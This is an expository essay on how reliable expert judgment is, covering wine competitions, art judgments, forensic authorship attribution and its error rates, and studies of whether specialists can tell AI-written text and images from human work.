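In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington (2021) examined the scores that 54 judges gave to 2,811 wines in a commercial competition. He used the correlations between judges, so no judge had to taste the same wine twice. Most judges' ratings had a strong positive correlation with the others', but those of about 10% of judges were indistinguishable from random numbers. He later argued that such judges should have no influence on the results. However, a judge with unusual but steady tastes would also fail to match the others, and only repeated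 blind tastings of the same wines could show that this judge was consistent.

Wine scores are not just noise, contrary to popular belief. Bodington found that most correlations between pairs of judges at the 2019 State Fair lay between 0.3 and 0.7, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. *An Analysis of Wine Critic Consensus* compared ratings of 853 Washington and California wines in prominent American publications and found a moderately high correlation between most pairs of publications. Whether the publications tasted blind made no difference to how well they agreed, which is some evidence against the idea that they agree only because they can see the label.

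Trained tasters do much better when the task is narrow. Earlier experiments found that they could match a single odour with a hit rate close to 100%, but could identify no more than three or four components of a mixture. To give a wine an overall score, they have to take in a complicated mixture and also decide how good it is. Kahneman and Klein described this kind of uneven skill among professionals generally.

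Judges who score consistently usually also distinguish between wines. A judge who gave every wine 85 points would be perfectly consistent, but the scores would be useless. UC Davis, summarising a study of expert tasters, reports that most of the judges were consistent while giving different wines widely different scores. It also reports that 64% of the judges told red wines apart better than white ones. The researchers suggested that judges may have used the colour of the reds as a cue to quality.

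### What a panel of four can fix

Competitions try to cancel out individual errors by averaging. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result from psychological testing, predicts how much this helps:

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between two judges' scores, and k is the number of judges on the panel. r_k is the expected correlation between the panel's average scores and those of a second panel of similar judges.

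The formula comes from splitting each score into a part that all the judges share and a part peculiar to one judge. If the total variation is 1, the shared part accounts for r of it and the individual part for 1 − r. Averaging k judges' scores leaves the shared variation unchanged but divides the individual variation by k. The shared part then makes up r / (r + (1 − r)/k) of the remaining variation, which is the same formula rearranged.

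With the range of correlations from the State Fair, the formula gives these values:

| Correlation between two judges | Panel of two | Panel of four | Panel of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Averaging the scores of four judges who agree poorly gives a usable result, but two such panels would still disagree about many medals. If individual judges' scores correlate at 0.3, it would take 21 judges for the average to reach a reliability of 0.9.

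Averaging judges' scores reduces independent noise but not the biases they share. If all four judges score darker wines higher because they expect them to taste richer, this bias counts as agreement in the formula, like the agreement among the three lawyers who all missed the new deadline. A developer who averages four specialists' grades of an AI model's answers likewise keeps any bias the specialists share.

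The formula also fails if judges influence one another. In the 1976 tasting known as the Judgment of Paris, a panel compared Californian and French wines. Bodington calculated the correlations between the judges' scores for the white wines, and one pair of judges had a correlation of 1.00 to two decimal places. The judges had reportedly discussed the wines while scoring them.

Some competition rules make panels look more unanimous than they are. De Nicolò and Dubois (2025), in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, describe an OIV rule that drops any score more than seven points from the panel's average. This removes an erratic judge's score, but it would also remove that of the one judge who noticed a fault. An average can hide disagreement even without such a rule. On a five-point scale, scores of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as 1, 3 and 5.

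*A Proposed System for Awarding Medals at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (Cicchetti, 2009) responds to Hodgson by proposing a scheme that averages four judges' scores, grades how well the judges agree, and treats agreement below 70% as unacceptable. A few competitions also test their judges. Neither measure would help a buyer compare medals from different competitions, because each competition sets its own thresholds. A wine with 88 points would win bronze at the Decanter World Wine Awards, silver at Mundus Vini and gold at the Concours Mondial de Bruxelles, according to the score ranges that De Nicolò and Dubois list.

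### White wine dyed red

Colour can bias a whole panel in the same direction. *The Color of Odors* (Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu, 2001) reports the best-known experiment, which tested 54 oenology (wine science) undergraduates at the University of Bordeaux. In the first session, the students compared a white Bordeaux with a red one, listing words for the smells and noting which wine had more of each. A week later they repeated the comparison with two more glasses, using their own lists in alphabetical order. Both glasses held the white wine from the week before, but the researchers had dyed one of them red. The students generally gave their red-wine words, such as cherry and blackcurrant, to the dyed glass, and their white-wine words, such as honey and pear, to the other.

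Colour clearly affected the students' choice of words. It is less clear how strong the effect was, because the students had to assign every word to one of the two glasses. A student who smelled no cherry in either would still have had to assign "cherry" to one of them, and the red glass was the obvious choice.

The dye may also have been slightly detectable. In a separate check, 50 people made 300 attempts in total to pick the odd glass out of three and succeeded 120 times. Morrot and colleagues call this no significant difference. But guessing would give about 100 successes, and if the trials were independent, the chance of getting at least 120 by luck is below 1%.

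In a later experiment, *How to transform the odor of a white wine*, Twistel, Von Castell and Oberfeld-Twistel (2022) avoided the forced choice by asking tasters to rate the strength of each smell. These tasters also found stronger red-wine smells in a white wine when it was dyed red. When the same wines were served in black glasses that hid the colour, the tasters still found some red-wine smells in the white wine, though weaker than in a real red. The researchers suggest that the red colour draws attention to smells that are already there. If so, the Bordeaux students were selectively noticing real smells more than they were imagining them.

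Popular accounts often exaggerate the Bordeaux study. Russo (2024), in *Visual cues can be deceptive*, an article for the Italian wine publisher Gambero Rosso, describes the students as professionals who evaluated a red wine and a dyed white one with "identical" results. The students never compared the dyed wine with a real red side by side, and nobody asked them whether it was a real red. Morrot and colleagues also report that people who smelled a wine without seeing it could tell red from white about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

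Experience doesn't seem to remove the effect. International Wine Challenge's *Fake rosé news* describes a 2019 study in which experienced tasters judged a white wine dyed pink to be more like a rosé than like the same white wine undyed, and associated it with red fruit. Knowledge may even make judgment worse in some respects. Bodington cites an experiment in which knowledgeable tasters were more likely than novices to let a wine's place in the sequence affect their choice.

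### Price and reputation

A wine's supposed origin also changes its score. In an experiment by Ashton that Bodington describes, judges rated New Jersey wines higher when they thought the wines came from California, and rated Californian wines lower when they thought they came from New Jersey. Price has a similar effect. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) cites a brain-imaging study in which people enjoyed the same wine more when they believed it cost more.

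In one study, people who learned that a beer contained vinegar before tasting it rated it lower than people who learned this after tasting but before rating it. Telling a judge to disregard a label is therefore unlikely to work as well as hiding the label until the tasting is over.

Goldstein and colleagues studied how people rate wine when they can't see the price, using 6,175 ratings of 523 wines from 17 American tastings. The wines cost between $1.65 and $150 a bottle, and neither the tasters nor the servers knew which wine was which. The 506 tasters were unpaid volunteers aged 21 to 88, and about 12% had some wine training, such as a sommelier course. Goldstein and colleagues call this trained group "experts", but a course is much less preparation than years of professional judging.

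Untrained tasters liked expensive wines slightly less. If one wine cost ten times as much as another, the statistical model predicted that untrained tasters would rate it about four points lower on a 100-point scale and trained tasters would rate it about seven points higher. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the evidence that trained tasters preferred expensive wine was weaker (p = 0.095). Price and training together explained only about 0.5% of the variation in ratings, so knowing the price would barely help predict whether a particular person liked a particular wine.

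Price is a poor measure of quality because critics help to set it, so a preference for expensive wines doesn't show that trained tasters detect quality that others miss. Goldstein and colleagues cite research showing that high ratings from the critic Robert Parker raised the price of Bordeaux wines. If wine courses teach people to like what critics like, trained tasters will prefer expensive wines whether or not those wines are better in any other sense. Goldstein and colleagues leave open whether the trained group had acquired its taste or had taken up wine because of an existing ability.

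### Paintings by artists, children and chimpanzees

Training had a similar effect on students who compared abstract paintings. In *Seeing the Mind Behind the Art*, Hawley-Dolan and Winner (2011) paired 30 paintings by abstract expressionists with paintings by children, apes, monkeys and elephants. The paintings in each pair matched in at least two of colour, line, brushstroke and medium. The researchers asked 32 studio-art students and 40 psychology students which painting in each pair they liked more and which was the better work. Some pairs had no labels, while others had labels such as "artist" and "child" that were either correct or swapped.

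Art students and psychology students both chose the professional's work more often than chance, typically between 60% and 70% of the time, according to Yong's *A child couldn't paint that* (2011). The art students liked the professional works more often than the psychology students did, but the two groups' answers did not differ when they were asked which painting was better. Art training apparently changed what the students enjoyed without making them better at picking out the professional's work.

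In The Wall Street Journal's *Could Your Child Really Paint That?* (2018), Winner reports that students without art training judged the professional's painting to be better 79% of the time with correct labels, 65% with none and 62% with swapped labels. Correct labels therefore helped much more than false ones hurt. This is more encouraging than the wine experiments, in which false information about price or origin shifted people's ratings. But the students could compare two paintings side by side, whereas a wine judge usually has to score each glass.

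These percentages measure accuracy only if the professional's painting was better in every pair, which no answer key can establish. A follow-up study asked which of the two paintings was by the artist, a question that does have a right answer. People got 63% right, close to the 65% who had picked the artist's work as better when there were no labels. They may have relied on the same impression for both questions. Participants in the original study often said they chose a professional work because it showed more intention or planning. Someone who judges quality by that impression will tend to underrate a good painting that looks unplanned.

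The 2011 experiment also could not separate the effect of human authorship from the effect of skill, because the professionals were famous painters. In *Traces of Intentionality*, Straffon, Perea‐García and colleagues (2025) therefore compared paintings by chimpanzees with paintings by adults who had no art training and two minutes for each picture. They showed 68 people recruited online 20 paintings, one at a time, and asked whether a human or an ape had made each one. Participants answered correctly 69% of the time. About half said they were unfamiliar with abstract art, and the study had no group of specialists, so it cannot show whether a curator would have done better.

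## Error rates in identifying who wrote a text

Researchers can measure errors in authorship analysis directly, because most texts have an undisputed author. They hide the author's name, ask an analyst or a computer program who wrote the text, and check the answer. Police want such analysis when someone sends a death threat. Courts may need it to decide whether a woman who died had typed the suicide note found on her computer.

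Authorship analysis starts from the idea of an idiolect, a person's distinctive version of a language. Ainsworth and Juola (2019), in *Who Wrote This?*, concede that nobody can prove that every idiolect is unique. They think most cases don't require such proof, because only a few people could have written the text.

### Features chosen by eye and words counted by computer

Some linguists closely read the disputed text alongside known writing by each candidate, looking for telling choices of spelling, punctuation or phrasing. Juola's *Error Treatment in Forensic Authorship Attribution* describes a British murder case in which prosecutors suspected a husband of sending texts from his dead wife's phone to give himself an alibi. The linguist Tim Grant compared 18 features. The wife's texts had "wen" for "when", while the husband wrote "wiv" and "dnt". Grant concluded that the husband had written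 the disputed messages.

The weakness of this approach is that the linguist chooses the features after seeing the texts. When Paul Ceglia sued Mark Zuckerberg for a share of Facebook, he relied on emails that Zuckerberg had supposedly sent. Another linguist compared 11 features, found differences in nine and concluded that Zuckerberg had not written the emails. Juola finds it unclear why the linguist picked those 11, or whether nine differences were statistically significant.

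Stylometry is the statistical study of style. Its practitioners try to settle on reliable features before they take a case, and then count them. They favour very common words such as "the" and "of", which writers use without much thought and on any topic. Grant points out in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* (2022) that either approach can be carried out by computer or by hand.

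The best-known stylometric measure is Delta, published by John Burrows in 2002. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) defines it as the mean absolute difference between the z-scores of frequent words. Analysts normally use a hundred or more of these words, but three are enough to show how it works.

1. Count how often each word occurs per 1,000 words in a collection of comparable texts. Work out the average rate and the standard deviation, which measures how much the texts vary.
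2. For each text in the case, subtract the average from the word's rate and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the z-score.
3. For each word, take the gap between the disputed text's z-score and the candidate's, ignoring plus and minus signs.
4. Average the gaps. The candidate with the smallest Delta is the closest match.

| Word | Average rate (standard deviation) | Disputed text | Candidate A | Candidate B |
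|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 (8) | 68, z = +1.0 | 60, z = 0 | 68, z = +1.0 |
| and | 30 (5) | 25, z = −1.0 | 26, z = −0.8 | 28, z = −0.4 |
| but | 5 (1) | 6, z = +1.0 | 6, z = +1.0 | 3, z = −2.0 |

Candidate A's gaps are 1.0, 0.2 and 0, so A's Delta is 0.4. Candidate B's gaps are 0, 0.6 and 3.0, which give a Delta of 1.2, so A is the closer match. B would have seemed closer on raw rates, because B differs from the disputed text by a total of six words per thousand and A differs by nine. The z-scores correct for the fact that "the" varies a lot from text to text and "but" hardly varies.

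Some candidate always has the smallest Delta, even if none of them wrote the text. After *Newsweek* named a man as the inventor of Bitcoin, a colleague of Juola's compared the original Bitcoin documents with writing by that man and six other people. One of the six matched better than *Newsweek*'s candidate. Juola argues in *The Rowling Case* (2015) that this result counts against *Newsweek*'s candidate but gives no reason to think the better match invented Bitcoin, since billions of people were not in the comparison.

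### How the error rate depends on the test

Deciding whether one particular person wrote a text (verification) is harder than choosing between candidate authors (attribution), because the analyst cannot concentrate on what distinguishes one candidate from another. Van Halteren (2019), in *Benchmarking Author Recognition Systems for Forensic Application*, tested his own program on both tasks. He used written texts from the British National Corpus, a large collection assembled in the 1990s, and varied the length and number of samples.

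| Question put to the program | Error rate in the best conditions | Error rate in the worst conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two texts does this sample come from? | 0.06% | 26.6% |
| Does this sample come from this text? | 1.3% | 42.2% |
| Did this author write this text? | 7.5% | About 50%, the same as guessing |

The 0.06% error rate is six mistakes in 10,000 choices. But the program was matching samples to a text, so the right answer shared the sample's topic and genre as well as its author. For each text, it also had seven known samples and three test samples, each 1,000 words long. In the worst conditions, it had two known samples and one test sample, each 125 words long. Quoting the 0.06% in court as the error rate for identifying an author would misrepresent what was measured.

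The figures for the second and third questions are equal error rates. A verification program gives each text a similarity score and labels it "same author" if the score is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false accepts, which credit the candidate with someone else's text, but increases false rejects, which miss the candidate's own work. A judge's threshold for saying "fake" involves the same kind of tradeoff. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally frequent. At 7.5%, the program wrongly accepts 7.5% of other people's texts and wrongly rejects 7.5% of the candidate's.

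This figure is useful for comparing programs but is a poor guide to how reliable a program will be in a particular case. Van Halteren could find the threshold that balances the two error rates because he knew who wrote each text, whereas an analyst in a live case has to set it in advance. A criminal court would also want far fewer false accepts than false rejects. The figure also doesn't account for the base rate. If police run the program on 100 people, one of whom wrote the threat, only about 11% of the people it accepts will be the writer.

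Real cases also tend to involve short texts. Grant cites figures from Germany's federal police in which criminal texts averaged 248 words between 2002 and 2005. On a single disputed passage of 250 consecutive words, van Halteren's program had an equal error rate of about 20% with 20 known samples of that length from the author, and about 30% with two.

Error rates can rise sharply when an analyst has only a few fewer known samples. When van Halteren built 125-word samples from random sentences and tested three at a time, the error rate was 17% to 19% with ten known samples. With seven, it was 41% in one run and 30% in another that differed only in which known samples he drew.

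Some authors were also much easier to recognise than others. The program easily recognised a novel by Stephen Gallagher. For Angela Robertson, it ranked several texts by other people above one of her own, because that text was a set of notes for her nephews and nieces, while her known samples were creative prose and literature papers. The overall error rate was 7.5%, but it would have been around 2% without problem texts by eight authors, most of them with some special circumstance such as a co-author. The overall rate therefore did not reflect the program's performance on either easy or hard authors. Van Halteren concluded that courts should probably not admit his program as it stood.

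### Combining several tests

In July 2013 an anonymous Twitter user announced that Robert Galbraith, author of the detective novel *The Cuckoo's Calling*, was really J.K. Rowling. The *Sunday Times* asked Patrick Juola, a computer scientist, to check. He compared the book with Rowling's *The Casual Vacancy* and with one crime novel each by Ruth Rendell, P.D. James and Val McDermid. He ran four tests, on word lengths, four-character sequences, pairs of words and the 100 most frequent words. In each test he ranked the four novelists by similarity to Galbraith. Only Rowling placed in the top two in every test, and she soon admitted that she had written the book.

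Juola puts the chance of falsely accepting Rowling as the author at 1 in 16. If someone else had written the book, she would have had an even chance of ranking in the top two on each of the four tests, and (½)⁴ = 1/16. For false rejections, he assumes that each test ranks the true author first 80% of the time. The true author then misses the top two on a test only 4% of the time (20% of 20%) and passes all four about 85% of the time, which leaves a 15% chance of a false rejection.

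Multiplying the chances is valid only if the tests err independently, which Juola calls the main caveat to his method. If the tests always ranked the four women in the same order, the chance of a false acceptance would be 1 in 2, however many tests he ran. The true chance is probably between that and the multiplied figure. The even chance assumed for each test is also doubtful, because James was born in 1920 and Rendell in 1930, and another writer of Rowling's generation might well have written more like Rowling than like James or Rendell.

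Juola also worked on the asylum case of a man who claimed to have written anonymous articles criticising his government, and who feared torture if the United States sent him home. Juola compared the anonymous articles with the man's signed ones and with work by five other columnists, using two tests that only the top-ranked author could pass. By the same arithmetic, the chance of a false acceptance was 1 in 36, but the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest applicant was 36%. Stylometrists had barely studied the language of the articles, and Juola admits that the 80% accuracy he assumed for each test was "little more than a guess". The man eventually got asylum.

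In his slides on error treatment, Juola suggests that if one test has a 30% error rate, two independent tests have a 9% rate and three have 2.7%. But 2.7% is the chance that all three tests are wrong (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), not the chance that the analyst is wrong. An analyst who goes with the majority of the three tests on a yes-or-no question will be wrong 21.6% of the time. All three tests will agree on the right answer 34% of the time and on the wrong one 2.7% of the time, so if the analyst gives a verdict only when they all agree, about 7% of the verdicts will be wrong.

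Shared causes of error make this much worse. Suppose that in a fifth of cases the author is writing in an unfamiliar genre, as Robertson was, and that each test fails 90% of the time in those cases and 15% of the time in the rest. The average error rate is still 30%.

| How the three tests err | All three wrong | All three right | Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.7% | 34% | 7% |
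| Together in hard cases | 15% | 49% | 23% |
| Always on the same texts | 30% | 70% | 30% |

Tests that share a weakness agree more often, so an analyst would probably feel more confident in the second row than in the first. To find out which row applies, a researcher has to run all the tests on the same texts with known authors and count how often they fail together.

### Experts who have no error rate

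Lawrence Solan, an American scholar of law and language, contrasts two imaginary experts. Lucy has taken tests and knows how often she is wrong. Lacy is confident in her method but has never tested it. If Lucy tells a jury that she errs in one case in ten and Lacy says she has no doubts, Lacy will sound like the better witness. But Lucy's evidence is more useful because the jury knows how much to discount it, whereas it can't tell whether Lacy is right 99% of the time or 60%.

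Under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, US federal judges can consider a technique's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, including evidence about who wrote a text. In a 2016 report on forensic methods that compare features, such as fingerprints and bite marks, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology went further. It held that an examiner's experience and judgment cannot substitute for measured accuracy. According to Grant, its requirements include a consistent procedure and error rates from well-designed studies by more than one group. The council did not examine authorship analysis.

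The US Department of Justice objected that no single error rate can cover an examiner's work, because accuracy depends on factors such as the quality of a fingerprint. Van Halteren's results support this objection, but they are also a reason to measure error rates under many conditions, and Lacy would still have no error rates.

Forensic linguists have rarely been tested under controlled conditions on texts whose authors are known. Grant, a practitioner himself, wrote in 2022 that his field seemed "uninterested or resistant to true validation studies", and that practitioners tend not to publish standard procedures for others to test. Nobody can therefore say whether a typical forensic linguist does better or worse than van Halteren's program. Juola would test methods rather than practitioners. Grant also prefers to test written procedures, but he would have a group of linguists follow them,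 which would measure the linguists' accuracy as well.

Knowing the details of a case probably biases linguists' judgments of who wrote a text. Grant describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners unknowingly re-examined prints from their own old cases, this time with case details that suggested the opposite conclusion. They contradicted their earlier verdicts in two-thirds of cases. A laboratory can withhold such details from fingerprint examiners, but linguists have to read the text itself, such as a ransom note, which can reveal them.

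Grant criticises his own early work on the same grounds. In 2004 London police told Grant they were holding a high-value terrorist and would have to release the man in forty hours unless someone could show that the man had written a certain document. Grant and three colleagues rushed to Scotland Yard and started reading. He now thinks he had compromised the analysis before it began.

Donald Foster, an American professor of English, correctly named the journalist Joe Klein in 1996 as the anonymous author of the political novel *Primary Colors*. He had also attributed "A Funeral Elegy", a poem printed in 1612 under the initials W.S., to Shakespeare, relying heavily on vocabulary and grammatical habits that it shared with Shakespeare's known work. The claim made the front page of the *New York Times*, and publishers added the poem to editions of Shakespeare. In 2002 the French scholar Gilles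 Monsarrat argued that the playwright John Ford wrote the poem, and Foster withdrew his claim. Two cases are too few to estimate Foster's error rate, but the second shows how such arguments can fail, because the shared habits were good evidence only if other poets of 1612 lacked them.

### Likelihood ratios and the conditions of the case

The likelihood ratio makes the analyst consider those other poets. It compares two probabilities:

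likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the suspect wrote the text) ÷ P(evidence, if someone else did)

Suppose a threatening letter contains the spelling "definately". The suspect spells the word that way 80% of the time, and so do 20% of comparable writers. The spelling is therefore four times as likely (80 ÷ 20) if the suspect wrote the letter as if a comparable writer did. If only 2% of comparable writers made the mistake, it would be 40 times as likely. An analyst who reports only that the spelling matches omits this ratio, so readers can't tell whether the evidence is weak or strong.

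A ratio of 40 multiplies the odds that the suspect wrote the letter by 40, so the final odds also depend on the other evidence. If the letter came from a computer that only four people could use, and nothing else distinguishes them, the odds start at 1 to 3 and rise to 40 to 3, or a 93% chance that the suspect wrote it. If any of 1,000 employees could have written it, the same ratio gives a chance of about 4%. Weighing the other evidence is the court's job, and Grant argues that experts who simply declare a match are taking over that job.

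To calculate a likelihood ratio, somebody must decide who the comparable writers are and find enough of their writing to count how often a feature appears. When several features are combined, they may not be independent. A person who misspells one word will probably misspell others, so multiplying the ratios for three misspellings would exaggerate the evidence. Jurors may also misinterpret the result. In experiments Grant cites, students acting as mock jurors shifted their beliefs less than the ratios warranted and sometimes took weak evidence of guilt as a sign of innocence.

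The program or person producing the ratio also needs testing. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* requires such tests to reflect the conditions of the case and to use relevant data. If the known writing consists of work emails and the disputed text is an anonymous product review, a test on pairs of emails meets neither requirement. Grant describes a voice comparison case in which an expert relied on a system that nobody had validated under the conditions of the case. A later test under those conditions produced markedly worse results, so the court had probably given the evidence too much weight.

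### Different kinds of writing, and writing with AI

Results from PAN, a long-running series of research contests, show how much error rates depend on the conditions. Teams submit programs, which the organisers run on texts whose authors the teams don't know. The usual score, AUC, is the chance that a program rates a random pair of texts by the same author as more likely to share an author than a random pair by different authors, so guessing gives 0.5.

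*Overview of the Cross-Domain Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2020* (Kestemont, Manjavacas and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest in which the best program scored 0.969. The texts were pieces of fan fiction, each about 21,000 characters long, and the training data included other pairs involving the same authors. Three years later, the organisers paired different kinds of language, such as a person's emails with transcripts of the same person speaking. *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2023* (Stamatatos, Kredens and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best score was 0.616 and that many programs did little better than guessing.

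Even 0.616 overstates how well the winning program worked, because its team had trained it on the previous year's data, which included this contest's pairs of essays and emails. On PAN's overall score, an average of several measures, the program got 0.888 for those pairs and no more than 0.62 for any other kind. A simple program the organisers entered for comparison answered "same author" for 99.8% of pairs and still came fifth of 31 on the overall score.

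Programs can also do well at detecting a change of author by noticing a change of subject. The task in PAN's *Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis 2026* (2026) is to find where one author stops and another begins within a document. Topics vary in the easy version, while every sentence in the hard version is on the same topic. In *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings*, Sung, Li and colleagues (2026) scored a perfect 1.0 on the easy version but 0.77 on the hard one, on a scale that accounts for both missed and false changes. They had tuned their system on the same texts, so both figures are probably a little high.

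These methods all assume that people's styles are stable enough to recognise, and AI assistance weakens that assumption. Mikros writes that people can now easily hand over parts of their writing, disguise their style or imitate someone else's. Language models also tend to write average, standardised prose without the irregularities that analysts look for. If two colleagues polish their emails with the same assistant, their styles may converge and produce a false accept. If a writer starts using an assistant in March, her April emails may no longer match her February ones, and the analyst may wrongly reject her as the author.

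In the research that Mikros reviews, GPT-4o's imitations of an author resembled one another but were still distinguishable from the author's real work. In a Japanese study, text from o1, a later OpenAI model, was closer to human writing than GPT-4o's. Both models are old as of late 2026, so the gap between AI and human writing may well have narrowed since.

AI assistance also complicates what "wrote" means. Grant distinguishes the person who supplies the sources, the one who puts the words together, the one who revises them and the one who signs. The distinction mattered in a dispute over a $50 billion arbitration award against Russia. Russia's expert concluded that the tribunal's assistant had written more than half the sections of the award. In reports answering that evidence, Grant and a colleague objected that a legal judgment may have several authors even within one section. In 2020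 the Hague Court of Appeal agreed that this was a problem for the analysis, and added that the arbitrators had taken responsibility for the text, whoever drafted it. Someone who signs an email that an AI model drafted and a colleague revised is in a similar position to the arbitrators.

Texts that people and AI models wrote together are hard to sort by type of collaboration. In a 2025 contest, the best of 21 programs scored 0.65 out of 1 at this task, according to *Overview of the ‘Voight-Kampff’ Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff et al., 2025). Van Halteren's error rates come from British writing of the early 1990s and earlier, before writers had help from AI. An analyst today first has to establish how the known samples were produced, since examiners can go wrong by trusting the comparison writing, as they did with the Hitler diaries. Samples from before 2022 are less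 likely to contain AI prose, but a person's own style may have changed since then.

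## Whether experts can tell AI-made text and images from human ones

Researchers have tested whether many kinds of specialists can tell AI-made text and images from real ones. Most did little better than guessing, but a few people were almost always right. A lecturer who wonders whether a student or an AI model wrote an essay often has only the essay to go on, and a radiologist judging whether an X-ray is real may have only the X-ray. An authorship analyst, by contrast, can usually compare a disputed text with the suspect's known writing.

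### Specialists reading in their own field

Fiedler and Döpke (2025) showed 63 university lecturers excerpts that resembled German theses and other academic writing. The lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, according to *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of 30 studies of how well people tell AI content from human content. They mistook the other 36% of the human texts for AI writing, so a department that acted on such judgments would falsely accuse many honest students.

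Other specialists in the review did no better. Twenty oral surgeons correctly identified whether AI or a human had written full-length manuscripts from their own field 54% of the time. Seventeen readers of medical school applications were correct on 56% of personal statements, and 60 trainee teachers were correct on 49.9% of student essays.

Ramos concludes that people, on average, do not reliably beat chance, which is probably a little too pessimistic. Only eight of the review's 34 accuracy estimates are clearly above 50%, but Ramos calculates the margin of error from the number of judges, as if each had judged a single item. This method gives the lecturers' overall accuracy of about 60% a range of 48% to 72%, which includes chance. If each lecturer judged several texts, the real range is narrower. Many of the other studies had fewer than 25 judges, so this method could only have detected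 a large advantage over chance.

Small panels can also seem more accurate than they are. The review lists 100% accuracy for two expert poets who both identified an AI-generated poem, but two people guessing at random would both be right one time in four. A more convincing exception is a pair of raters who read applications to a physical therapy course and identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

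A very low score can also be ambiguous. Twenty university language instructors recognised only 28% of machine translations. They may have had the wrong idea of what machine translation looks like, or they may have been reluctant to say "machine". We can't tell which without knowing their false alarm rate.

In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) tested whether urologists could recognise abstracts written by newer AI models. They removed the titles and other identifying details from 15 published urology papers, then had three models each write an abstract from the text of every paper. Eight urologists read the 45 AI abstracts and the 15 published ones without knowing which was which. They correctly identified 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones.

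The urologists' accuracy depended heavily on the model. They recognised 56.8% of the abstracts by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as AI-written and 50.9% of those by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but only 40.0% of those by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They could hardly tell Claude's abstracts from human ones, judging Claude's to be human 60.0% of the time and the human ones 62.4% of the time.

Urologists who felt sure were no more likely to be right. They agreed with one another about as often as expected by chance, scoring −0.009 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so an editor would have learned nothing from whether a second urologist agreed with the first.

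Only one of the eight urologists held a senior (attending) post, so the panel was less experienced than a typical journal's reviewers. The published abstracts date from 2025 and 2026, and some of their authors may have used AI. If so, a urologist who flagged such an abstract as AI-written would have been marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

### Practice with AI writing

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) got very different results in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*. They hired five freelancers to read 60 articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as *National Geographic* and *The New York Times*. GPT-4o wrote the other half from the real articles' headlines, subtitles and lengths. Four freelancers either did not use AI models or did not use them for writing, and they told the two kinds of article apart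 about as well as they would have by guessing. The fifth edited AI text every day and was almost always right.

The researchers then recruited four more people with a background like the fifth reader's, and all four did well on the same articles. On average, the five frequent users caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones. The other four original readers caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged about 52%. The frequent users were only slightly more confident, averaging 4.39 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.03 for the others.

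The frequent users read four more batches of 60 articles. In one, the AI articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in another they came from GPT-4o and went through an extra round of paraphrasing. The last two batches used o1-pro, then OpenAI's newest model. For the final batch, Russell and colleagues had the readers list the clues they relied on, then instructed o1-pro to avoid them. The readers never learned which of their answers were wrong. Their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles, an o1-pro article that they judged to be human-written.

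The readers were less accurate individually than by majority vote. One wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. Another caught only five of the 30 ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the 30 in the final batch, because o1-pro used contractions and slang and this reader took informality as a sign of a human author. The majority vote stayed accurate because the other readers relied on different cues. One had noticed that AI articles often quoted people called Emily or Sarah, and at least one of those names appears in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones. Another concentrated on whether quotations sounded like speech. Averaging works much better for such a group than for one whose members all rely on the same cue, such as wine judges who all see the same dark colour.

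The readers cited vocabulary most often, in 53% of their explanations. They recognized words that models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". Sentence structure came next, at 36%, including phrases like "not only ... but also" and frequent lists of three. They also noticed faultless grammar and vaguely optimistic endings. When they mistook human writing for AI output, it was often because the writer had used one of the typical AI words.

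The readers who rarely used AI also had theories, but wrong ones. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, and they expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the opposite was true. They also attributed anything written in a neutral tone to AI, which caused many of their false alarms. The Czech readers who expected AI prose to be stiff and hard to read made the same kind of mistake.

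Expertise in a text's subject does little to help people tell whether AI wrote it, but experience with AI writing can help a great deal. This is likely because people who ask a model for drafts know that a machine wrote them, so after a few hundred drafts they have seen a few hundred correctly labelled examples. Lecturers and editors seldom find out whether AI wrote the submissions they judge.

Five readers are a small group. Their majority vote correctly labeled all 150 human articles, but a panel that wrongly flags 2% of human texts would do the same about one time in 20, and even a 2% error rate matters when few texts are AI-written. The models were also from 2024, and clues can go out of date quickly. The reader who failed on o1-pro had done well one batch earlier. The readers did notice the difficulty. Their average confidence fell to 4.21 on the first o1-pro batch, and in the final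 batch they gave 15% of their verdicts the lowest possible confidence rating.

### X-rays and laboratory images

A fake X-ray could support a false insurance claim. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a test of 17 radiologists from six countries, with 0 to 40 years of experience. Half of the 264 X-rays were real. ChatGPT made some of the fakes, which showed many parts of the body, and RoentGen, a Stanford model, made the rest, which were all chest X-rays.

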